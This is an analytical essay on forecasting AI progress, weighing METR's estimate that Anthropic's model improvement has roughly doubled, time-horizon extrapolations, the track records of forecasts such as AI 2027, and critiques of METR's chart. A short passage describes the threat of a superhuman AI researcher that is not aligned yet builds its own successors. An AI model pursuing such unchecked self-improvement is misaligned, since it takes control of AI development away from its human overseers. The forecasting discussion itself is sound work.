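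A single straight line best fitted the fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration. But the three measures that did accelerate consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and developers can train models on the result. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Several upward-bending curves also fitted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the analysis is much better evidence that progress got faster than of how fast it will be next year.

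Progress on the capability index may have sped up again since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the trend for earlier reasoning models. A steady gain of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have led to about 167 or 168. A single record above the trend is weak evidence of faster progress.

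No ECI score marks AGI, so the index can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive. It is more useful for detecting a change of pace, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect the rapid acceleration that might follow if AI automated AI research. Detecting such a change would take a while. If the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the best model three months later would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, about the gap between the two smallest versions of GPT-5.

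### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR looked for that acceleration inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

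METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

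When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations, according to a summary of the assessment by Globaia. If Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025, some of its rapid progress since then was catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If the rivals' earlier models had more training aimed at these benchmarks, their scores overstated their ability and 1.4 is too low.

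Research acceleration is the factor by which AI speeds up the development of further AI. A faster rate of improvement isn't enough to show it, because the company might have hired more people or bought more chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

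Outsiders can't check that 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. Readers can see a published graph that supports some acceleration, but they have to take the judgment about its cause largely on trust.

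In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph with a jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest family of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. This also fits quite well. Todd had earlier suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might owe its scores to an unusually large training run, since it cost about five times as much to use. METR's finding about compute is evidence against this explaining the whole change. However, dprkay points out that METR may have meant only that compute was not growing faster than before, which would still allow for a single jump.

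In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a similar thread, the blogger nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. The industry's best ECI scores began to climb twice as fast in 2024, and nearly all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace didn't double until late 2025. If coding agents had added a second acceleration on top of the first, one might expect some company to be moving at four times the original pace, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each doubled their pace only once.

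Nostalgebraist's account explains the timing and size of the break fairly well, and it agrees with METR's view that AI was not the main cause in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgment that AI is the main cause now, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for that judgment. A second break in OpenAI's own trend would be hard to reconcile with the account. A fairly straight line at both companies through 2027 would make it much more plausible.

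### What a doubling would require

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by well over a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in METR's assessment and has not seen the redacted material.

Progress in capabilities comes partly from training compute and partly from better methods, which let a developer get more out of the same compute. Suppose methods normally contribute a share *s* of the growth in capabilities and compute contributes the rest. To double the rate of growth while compute grows as before, methods have to improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is a half and 2.5 times if *s* is two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's figures are uncertain.

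Better methods require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of each. If experiment compute does not grow any faster, speeding up discovery by 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace requires still more labour, which Cotra estimates at perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

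The estimates are close, but Cotra's number is sensitive to assumptions that nobody has measured well, and people often misjudge how much a tool has helped them. Kwa (2026), also of METR, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming that the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every standard economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption is a large one, since a model can easily write three lines where a person would have written one.

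### More automation without more speed

Google DeepMind's figures show why the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was by then writing more than 75% of the company's production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the share of code changes in which AI did about three quarters of the work rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. About 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from a person.

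On 29 November, however, the same outlet reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster release schedule. He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements may be true. AI could contribute a lot to each model while the rate of improvement stays the same, if it is offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The pace could also have changed after the period the October report covered.

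Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that ships its improvements in smaller pieces can appear to be speeding up, so Epoch AI adjusts for this in its analysis. A measured index is better evidence than an executive's general remark about his company's products. But the index is still a company's measure of itself, and there is no published equivalent at Google of METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

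The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned in September against treating automation as evidence of faster progress. He was responding to an Anthropic chart showing how much of its internal research work it had handed to AI, and to people who took the chart as a sign of superintelligence. He argued that delegating a task is different from automating it, and that automating tasks is different from automating the whole process or making faster progress. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point. They ship somewhat faster but still need their engineers, and it is unclear how much users have gained.

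Narayanan expects research to go the same way. AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. People would therefore remain a bottleneck even if every task were automated. He also thinks science has a more general problem, because individual researchers have become more productive while collective progress has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas.

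This is a strong reply to arguments based on lines of code, and Google's steady index fits it well. It is weaker against METR's assessment, which came two months later and started from how fast the models were improving. Rejecting that assessment too would require either another explanation for the rise in AECI, such as nostalgebraist's, or the view that benchmark scores are rising faster than real ability. Narayanan leans towards the second because he believes that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. Naam makes a similar criticism of METR's horizons by comparing them with company data.

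### The time left

Research acceleration matters most to the warning argument because every other forecast depends on it. Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue at the same rate. If AI is doing a growing share of the research behind the trend, progress will speed up, and a line through past data will overstate the time left. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automated research would compress many years of progress into months.

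Even a much milder acceleration is enough to spoil a plan. In the invented chart, the doubling time is six months and month-long tasks are 44 months away. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would fall to about 32 months, and the licensing law, which needs three years to take effect, would be four months late instead of eight months early.

The acceleration would also be hard to notice in time. After the first two doublings, the faster curve is only eighteen days ahead of the steady one. METR's error margins for a single model are far wider than that, so a legislator could check the chart for a year and see no sign of acceleration.

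It is uncertain how far this has gone. Cotra argues that if the speed-up compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. One obvious candidate is spending. By dprkay's reading of a company graph, the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers doubled their spending on AI in about five weeks, to around $7,500 a day each at list prices, and spending can't keep doubling like that for long. Another is the need for human researchers. By Globaia's account, METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers at Anthropic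 described "signs of life". If progress still depends on a few thousand human researchers, it may speed up for a while and then settle at a steady pace.

The assessment did surprise informed people. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz says that with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument harder to defend, and outsiders could see those scores only with Anthropic's agreement.

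This delay shortens whatever warning the curve provides. On 5 November METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double at the rate The Information reported for METR's new tasks.

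## The case that curves give usable advance warning

A sixteen-week delay matters less if the trend has already given a year or two of warning. Some AI developers and professional AI forecasters think it has, and that the hard part is getting anyone to extrapolate from it.

In his September 2025 essay *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Anthropic researcher Julian Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI bubble to the first weeks of Covid-19. Anyone who extended the case numbers then could see roughly how big the pandemic would be and when, but politicians and journalists still treated it as a remote possibility. He thought people were making the same mistake with AI when they judged progress by whether two successive models felt different in conversation. He instead extended METR's task-horizon trend and predicted that models would be able to work for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026.

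Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a related point in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, writing that every few months the public decides either that AI has stalled or that a breakthrough has changed everything, while the underlying ability rises smoothly. Both men work for a company that gains if people believe this, but the swings in mood are real. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and completely reversed his view two months later. Its host, Rob Wiblin, had recorded a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened, but the mood changed again before he published it. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, METR's measured horizon rose by half, about as much as the long-run trend predicts.

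The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has relied on METR's chart more than most. It called the chart the "best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The article also quotes Zhengdong Wang, a Google DeepMind engineer, who described the chart as many people's introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal.

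Forecasters who extend a regular trend get a date, specific to the month, that others can check. Someone who thinks that AGI could come tomorrow or in several decades can't be proved wrong next year and has no reason to do anything in particular this year. A date also lets people rehearse. In March 2026 METR published Thomas Kwa's account of an exercise in which its researchers spent two hours pretending to have AIs with a task horizon of about 200 hours.

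### How much notice the line gives

METR's measurements can replace the invented numbers in the formula for the wait. The target is a working month of 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. METR's corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 is 12 hours, which is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings short of the target. The table gives the wait in days at three doubling times: the 3.6 months that The Information reported in November, and METR's January estimates for the trends since 2023 and since 2019. The first and last rows start from the two ends of the 95% interval for Opus 4.6.

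| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 130.8 days | Every 196.5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.3 hours | 5.0 | 545 | 651 | 978 |
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 416 | 497 | 747 |
| 66 hours | 1.3 | 147 | 175 | 263 |

In the middle row, models reach month-long tasks between late March 2027 and late February 2028. Across the whole table, the dates range from July 2026 to October 2028. Anyone planning from that one measurement in February would have had to allow for between five and 32 months of notice.

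The central figures range from 14 to 25 months of notice, roughly what Yudkowsky's claim allows. That could still be useful, since people can do a lot in 14 months if they start at once.

Forecasting four or five years ahead is much harder. The fastest and slowest doubling times in the table give horizons that differ by a factor of 2.8 after one year and about 165 after five. Fitting the line more carefully won't help much, because the disagreement is about which past period the future will resemble.

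The arithmetic also assumes that each doubling is as hard as the last. This assumption fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they get longer. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, the relationship between length and difficulty is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which supports projections that start at 12 hours. But the trend since 2023 starts with GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes, so it includes the easier range and may slightly overstate the pace.

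The extrapolations could be checked by 20 November. A 12-hour horizon in early February would have grown to 74, 55 or 33 hours by then, depending on which of the three doubling times is used.

Faisal reported a working week, or about 40 hours, which is closest to the slowest of the three. A forecaster who ignored Opus 4.6 and extended the trend since 2023 from its predecessor, Opus 4.5, would have predicted 36 hours. The 12-hour estimate was probably a bit high, and a forecaster who updated heavily on it would have done worse than one who kept to the trend.

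Restarting the forecasts from 40 hours moves the three dates for month-long tasks to July, August and December 2027. The fast forecast is now three months later and the slow one two months earlier, so the gap between them has shrunk from eleven months to six. A usable warning should narrow like this as the date approaches. This is a loose check, though, because the November figure is rounded, comes from the press and is based on a different set of tasks.

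### How the forecasts did

Schrittwieser predicted that task horizons would reach a full working day by mid-2026. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 reached that length early, although the lower end of the interval was 5.3 hours. People who tried to make better forecasts than the trend line had more mixed results.

At the start of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, with perhaps an eight-hour task horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, but he suspected this pace reflected a one-time jump and expected a doubling time of about 170 days from then on. At that rate, horizons would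 reach two weeks around the start of 2028.

Projecting GPT-5's 137 minutes forward at 170 days per doubling gives 15.5 hours for 20 November 2026, but the reported figure is 40 hours. Part of the gap comes from the starting measurement. In January METR measured GPT-5 again on its larger task set and got 214 minutes, which projects to 24 hours at the same rate. The rest comes from underestimating the pace. Going from 214 minutes to 40 hours in that time takes one doubling every 135 days, the rate Greenblatt had already seen and did not expect to last.

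In the spring, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raised the estimated probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to a bit below 30%. It attributes the change to several models in a row beating expectations and to agents doing what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on large software projects. The work was easy to check, so agents could write their own tests and use them to keep correcting mistakes. The paper estimates that horizons on such tasks are around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and possibly well over 100 times, up from an earlier estimate of about 4. The probability of full automation by the end of 2028 had been put at 25% little more than a year earlier, and the horizon had kept doubling about every four months since then.

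On 14 January, Cotra forecast that AI agents would have a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of 2026, meaning that they would succeed half the time at software tasks that take people 24 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth looked faster. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was 40. By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had solved at least once 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December, and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

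The level reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her March guess. Unless there is a large jump in the last weeks of the year, the March guess will have missed by more than the January forecast it replaced. Cotra warned that METR might be unable to build tasks hard enough to measure the true figure, so the comparison is not entirely fair to her. Still, it suggests that a single surprising model is a poor reason to abandon a trend.

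### The AI Futures Project's dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known forecast built on a faster curve. One of its graphs shows task horizons growing faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In its scenario, AI automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

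Four months later, *tdko's shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, compared the graph with GPT-5. The curve reached four-hour tasks at 80% success by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 was at 25 minutes for the same success rate. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, replied that the curve was a simplified version of their model and that people could reasonably judge them on it. He added that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the model's own central path to 2027.

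In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the 80% horizon had moved at 1.04 times the pace of the central path and 0.66 times the pace of the graphed curve, which contained an error. The central path is the better test of their reasoning, although a model that can produce many paths will usually produce one that fits. The graph is the better test of a public warning because it is what readers saw.

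Across all the quantitative predictions in AI 2027, progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later revised to about 75%. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached slightly more, about $20 billion. That overall pace is respectable for a scenario that many people dismissed as science fiction, but it would still mean takeoff came a year or more later than the 2027 forecast.

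The group's dates have moved a good deal since. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029, meaning an AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it.

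In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to automate all white-collar work would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that it would arrive before 2028. Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they inferred that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of arrival before 2028 below 4%.

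That forecast missed badly at very short range, and it erred toward too little alarm. The error came from the estimate of research acceleration, not from the horizon trend, which had hardly changed. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement among these methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them depend on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own figures.

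### Errors of level and errors of slope

This record contains errors of level and errors of slope. An error of level makes every horizon too long or too short by the same factor, which shifts the forecast date by a fixed amount, however distant the target. An error of slope is a wrong doubling time, and its effect on the forecast date grows with every doubling still to come.

ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at 130.8 days per doubling. Counting the failed human attempts that METR leaves out would raise horizons by 28% to 47% and bring the forecast date forward by seven to ten weeks. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date by only 50 days over 3.8 doublings, but by 131 days over ten. METR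 may also have timed stronger people on the harder tasks, an untested bias that could affect the slope.

Errors in level can also be large. Naam compares horizons at 80% success with those OpenAI and Google report from internal work. Figures extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer than the companies' own, and those from the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times longer. If the companies' figures grew at the same rate as METR's, a factor of 33 would mean a delay of 22 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October, and at that rate the delay would be longer.

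The error in the slope did the most harm to early planning. Suppose a legislator began work on the licensing law that takes three years in March 2025, as soon as METR published what was then the best chart available. With a horizon of one hour and a doubling time of 207 days, month-long tasks were due in spring 2029, and the law would have been ready a year in advance. On the projections from November 2026, those tasks are due between July and December 2027, and the law will be three to eight months late.

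### Which horizon to aim at

All of these calculations need a target horizon, and a working month is only a convenient choice. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that they don't know what horizon corresponds to an AI that can replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon does. This is one reason they looked for other quantities to extrapolate, such as AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers.

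The forecast date depends heavily on the horizon chosen as the threshold. If the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 130.8 days, it reaches a working month in August 2027, a working year in November 2028 and three working years in June 2029. The AI Futures Project reports in its first-quarter update that Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary for automated coding from three years to one. On this trend, that revision moves the forecast for automated coding seven months earlier, with no change in what the models can do.

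Greenblatt's August 2025 forecast shows how much a forecast can depend on judgment even when it starts from a trend. Extending the trend put 80% success on month-long tasks about four years away. With no fitted line for the later steps, he guessed that automating research engineering would take roughly another two years, and that fully automating AI research would take between three months and a year and a half after that.

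There is also an argument that the target lies at infinity. If an AI can notice and repair its own mistakes as well as people can, no task is too long for it, and its horizon has no limit. A steady exponential never gets there. A curve whose doublings keep getting shorter does: if the first takes *d* days and each takes a fraction *r* of the time of the one before, all the doublings together take

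*d* / (1 − *r*).

With *d* at 130.8 days, this is 3.6 years if *r* is 0.9 and 7.2 years if it is 0.95. Like the slight acceleration in the invented chart, the difference between the two would not show up in the first year of measurements. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model because the equivalent setting could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model gives time horizons less influence and uses 8 parameters instead of 33.

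Cotra doubts that horizons mean much beyond a few weeks, for a different reason. Several people can't usefully split up the work of debugging one failing test, but a team can divide a month-long project, and always divides one that takes years. Very long tasks may therefore be mostly bundles of shorter ones. In the extreme case, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some of them managing the rest. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. A colleague of hers has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

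Identifying the task horizon at which AI becomes dangerous is no easier than identifying the one that corresponds to AGI. Lifland and colleagues think the superhuman AI researcher is the point to worry about, because companies are not on track to align it and might use it to build its successors anyway. They define it by whom a company would choose to fire, which does not translate into a task length in hours. An adviser who takes Cotra's extreme case seriously might watch for 80-hour tasks, and one who shares Kokotajlo's earlier view might wait for three-year tasks. The two targets are 6.2 doublings apart, or 27 months at 130.8 days per doubling. In the February calculation, replacing the fastest doubling time with the slowest moved the date by only 11 months.

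## The case that the curves do not measure what matters

An adviser who waits for 80-hour tasks and one who waits for three-year tasks disagree about where the danger starts, but both assume that time horizons are a guide to it. Several critics question the curves' construct validity, meaning whether they track what people use them to measure. If METR's hours make models look more capable than they are, the danger is further away than the chart suggests, but if the hours are merely unreliable, it could as easily be closer.

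### The tasks and the people who timed them

Nathan Witkin makes the harshest case in his Transformer article, which concludes that METR's chart cannot be saved. His first objection is that the tasks are tame. By METR's own account, a program scores every result, no other agents get in the way, resources seldom run short, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and little changes unless the agent changes it. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the 2025 study succeeded even 30% of the time. Witkin thinks there is a strong case for making that the headline result.

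Those models are old now, and agents were improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidy ones. But *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's tasks average 3.2 on the 16-point messiness scale and that none scores above 8. Similar progress within the bottom half of the scale is weak evidence about a job that would score 12, so this complaint is, if anything, stronger than Witkin makes it.

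Witkin also suspects that models have seen some of the answers. About a third of the full HCAST collection, which supplies most of METR's tasks longer than a minute, has public solutions. He traced 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 study and found that 11 had public solutions and another 10 consisted of public tasks without public solutions. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* restricts the analysis to private tasks, but excludes GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because none of them had solved a fully private task, so private tasks can't confirm the early part of the trend.

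Witkin mainly criticizes the human timings. METR found most of its engineers through its staff's professional networks, and he calculates that the timing for each HCAST task rests on about three successful attempts. METR also paid by the hour, with a bonus for success and another for the fastest person on each task. On a task that takes four hours on average, someone earning $80 an hour would get a $320 bonus for being fastest. With a one-in-three chance of winning, that bonus is worth about $107, or an hour and twenty minutes' pay, so people could earn more by working slowly. Some of the measured time also had little to do with difficulty. In recordings of tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, METR found that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

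The estimates for long tasks can be odd too. The HCAST contributor noticed that METR's data listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

METR did not comment to Transformer before publication. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for general readers, mentions that one of the chart's authors has publicly defended its central findings. The 2025 paper had already addressed part of the criticism by arguing that the trend would matter even if every horizon were wrong by a factor of ten. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, or about two years of progress at the original pace and 14 months at the pace since 2023.

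This defence works only if the error is about the same at every task length, and Witkin thinks it isn't. A specialist can't do a one-minute task much faster than anyone else, but might finish a "16-hour" task in an afternoon. Suppose METR's times are right at one minute and ten times too long at 16 hours, with the error growing steadily in between and beyond. The factor of ten is invented, but it lies within the 5-to-18-fold gap that METR measured between outside contractors and its own maintainers. A recorded rise from one minute to 16 hours, nearly ten doublings, would really be a rise from one minute to 96 minutes, or 6.6 doublings. The doubling time would lengthen from 130.8 days to 197. A recorded horizon of 40 hours would really be about three hours, and month-long tasks would arrive in January 2030 instead of August 2027.

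So Witkin is right that such an error would matter a great deal, but the evidence that it exists is much weaker. He also argued that METR's margins of error leave out the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and that the true margins would be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included that uncertainty in November, the margins on the horizons widened by only 14% and the doubling time hardly changed.

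Such a check catches random error, but not a bias that grows with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If METR did, those tasks are longer than it recorded and true growth is faster than the chart shows, the opposite of what Witkin expects. I don't see how argument could settle this, but METR could settle much of it by having specialists redo some of the long tasks or by releasing the data ErnestScribbler has asked for.

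METR also defends its trend by arguing that horizons grew exponentially in other fields. In a comment on his Transformer article, Witkin replies that those benchmarks share the same faults, since annotators guessed many of the task times and AI companies train hard on all of the benchmarks. This is a fair objection to counting each field as separate confirmation, but shared faults don't by themselves produce steady exponential growth.

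### What the companies see at work

Ramez Naam starts from what agents do inside AI companies. To get his 33-fold and 41-fold gaps at 80% success, he estimates the METR horizon that corresponds to a model's ECI score and divides it by the horizon the company found on its own work. He also compares the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

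The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes how its researchers use coding agents and where the agents remain uneven. For Google, Naam uses the model card, a technical summary, for Gemini 4 Argon. A single time horizon averages over large differences between kinds of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own and manage 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

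Naam lists three objections to his comparison, including that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. This objection has some merit. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon, in February, was 1 hour and 3 minutes. Extending that to 1 September gives 3.2 hours if the horizon doubles every 130.8 days and 5.3 hours if it doubles every 88.6. Both are far below the 26.7 hours from the ECI conversion, and they reduce the gap with OpenAI's 12 minutes from 133-fold to between 16-fold and 27-fold.

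Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain why the frontier ratios are about four times the like-for-like ratios, but it could not explain the 33 and 41 themselves. In response to the wider problem, Naam asks Anthropic for the kind of data that OpenAI has released. The gap in the data is a serious problem for a warning, because the leading company's progress matters most.

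The last objection is that real work includes requests nobody could complete as stated, and these lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. The invented agent had horizons of 2 hours at 50% success and 26 minutes at 80%. If 15% of its tasks become impossible, it has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon drops to about 5 minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only to 80 minutes. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

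METR's 80% figures are also shaky. In a January note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) calls the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and explains that its two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom separately, so doing better on very hard tasks can lower the 80% figure. Moss (2026) concludes in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long. If so, much of Naam's gap at 80% comes from how METR fits its curve.

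Comparing 50% horizons avoids most of this. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of between two and three hours. According to the November reports, models such as GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, which is 13 to 20 times longer. This gap is smaller than the one in Naam's headline figures, but still large.

The gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures might be mostly a difference of units. METR's hours are how long the work takes a capable person who is new to it. If OpenAI's are how long it takes researchers who know their own code, one would expect a gap of roughly 5 to 18 times even if both are right. In that case the chart is accurate about what it measures, and people misread it when they picture a "40-hour task" as a week of their own job.

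The slow growth that Naam reports at OpenAI from June to October would matter more, because if it continued, it would push the dates back by years instead of months. But the record covers only four months at one company, and it concerns the fragile 80% figure. Researchers also tend to give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress unless OpenAI kept the mix of tasks fixed.

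There is good reason to expect AI to improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven gains in code and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. According to Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article, the central question is how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. METR tried to find out with its judgement tasks, but they don't yet give a trend.

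### Equal steps on an unequal ruler

Even a perfect set of tasks would leave the problem of scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but one exam mark is not a fixed amount of ability. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 is probably better at maths than one who scores 4, but the marks don't show how much better, and nobody would take them to mean 50%.

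He applies this to METR's chart by comparing horizons with raw scores. A model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional 6% of METR's tasks it solves, or about 14 tasks in a set of 228. A steady rise in tasks solved therefore appears as exponential growth when measured in hours.

Treating time horizons as amounts of ability leads to an implausible conclusion. Lewis gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 a horizon of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than the earlier figure, so ten weeks of work at one company would have added more ability than the entire history of AI before it. On a logarithmic scale, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, which seems about right for a good new model.

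Lewis suspects that the exponential trend reflects people more than AI. The time a person needs seems to rise very steeply as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student might answer in minutes a question that would take an amateur weeks with the textbooks, and we don't usually conclude that the student is a thousand times better at maths. If human time rises exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will show exponential growth when its progress is measured in human hours.

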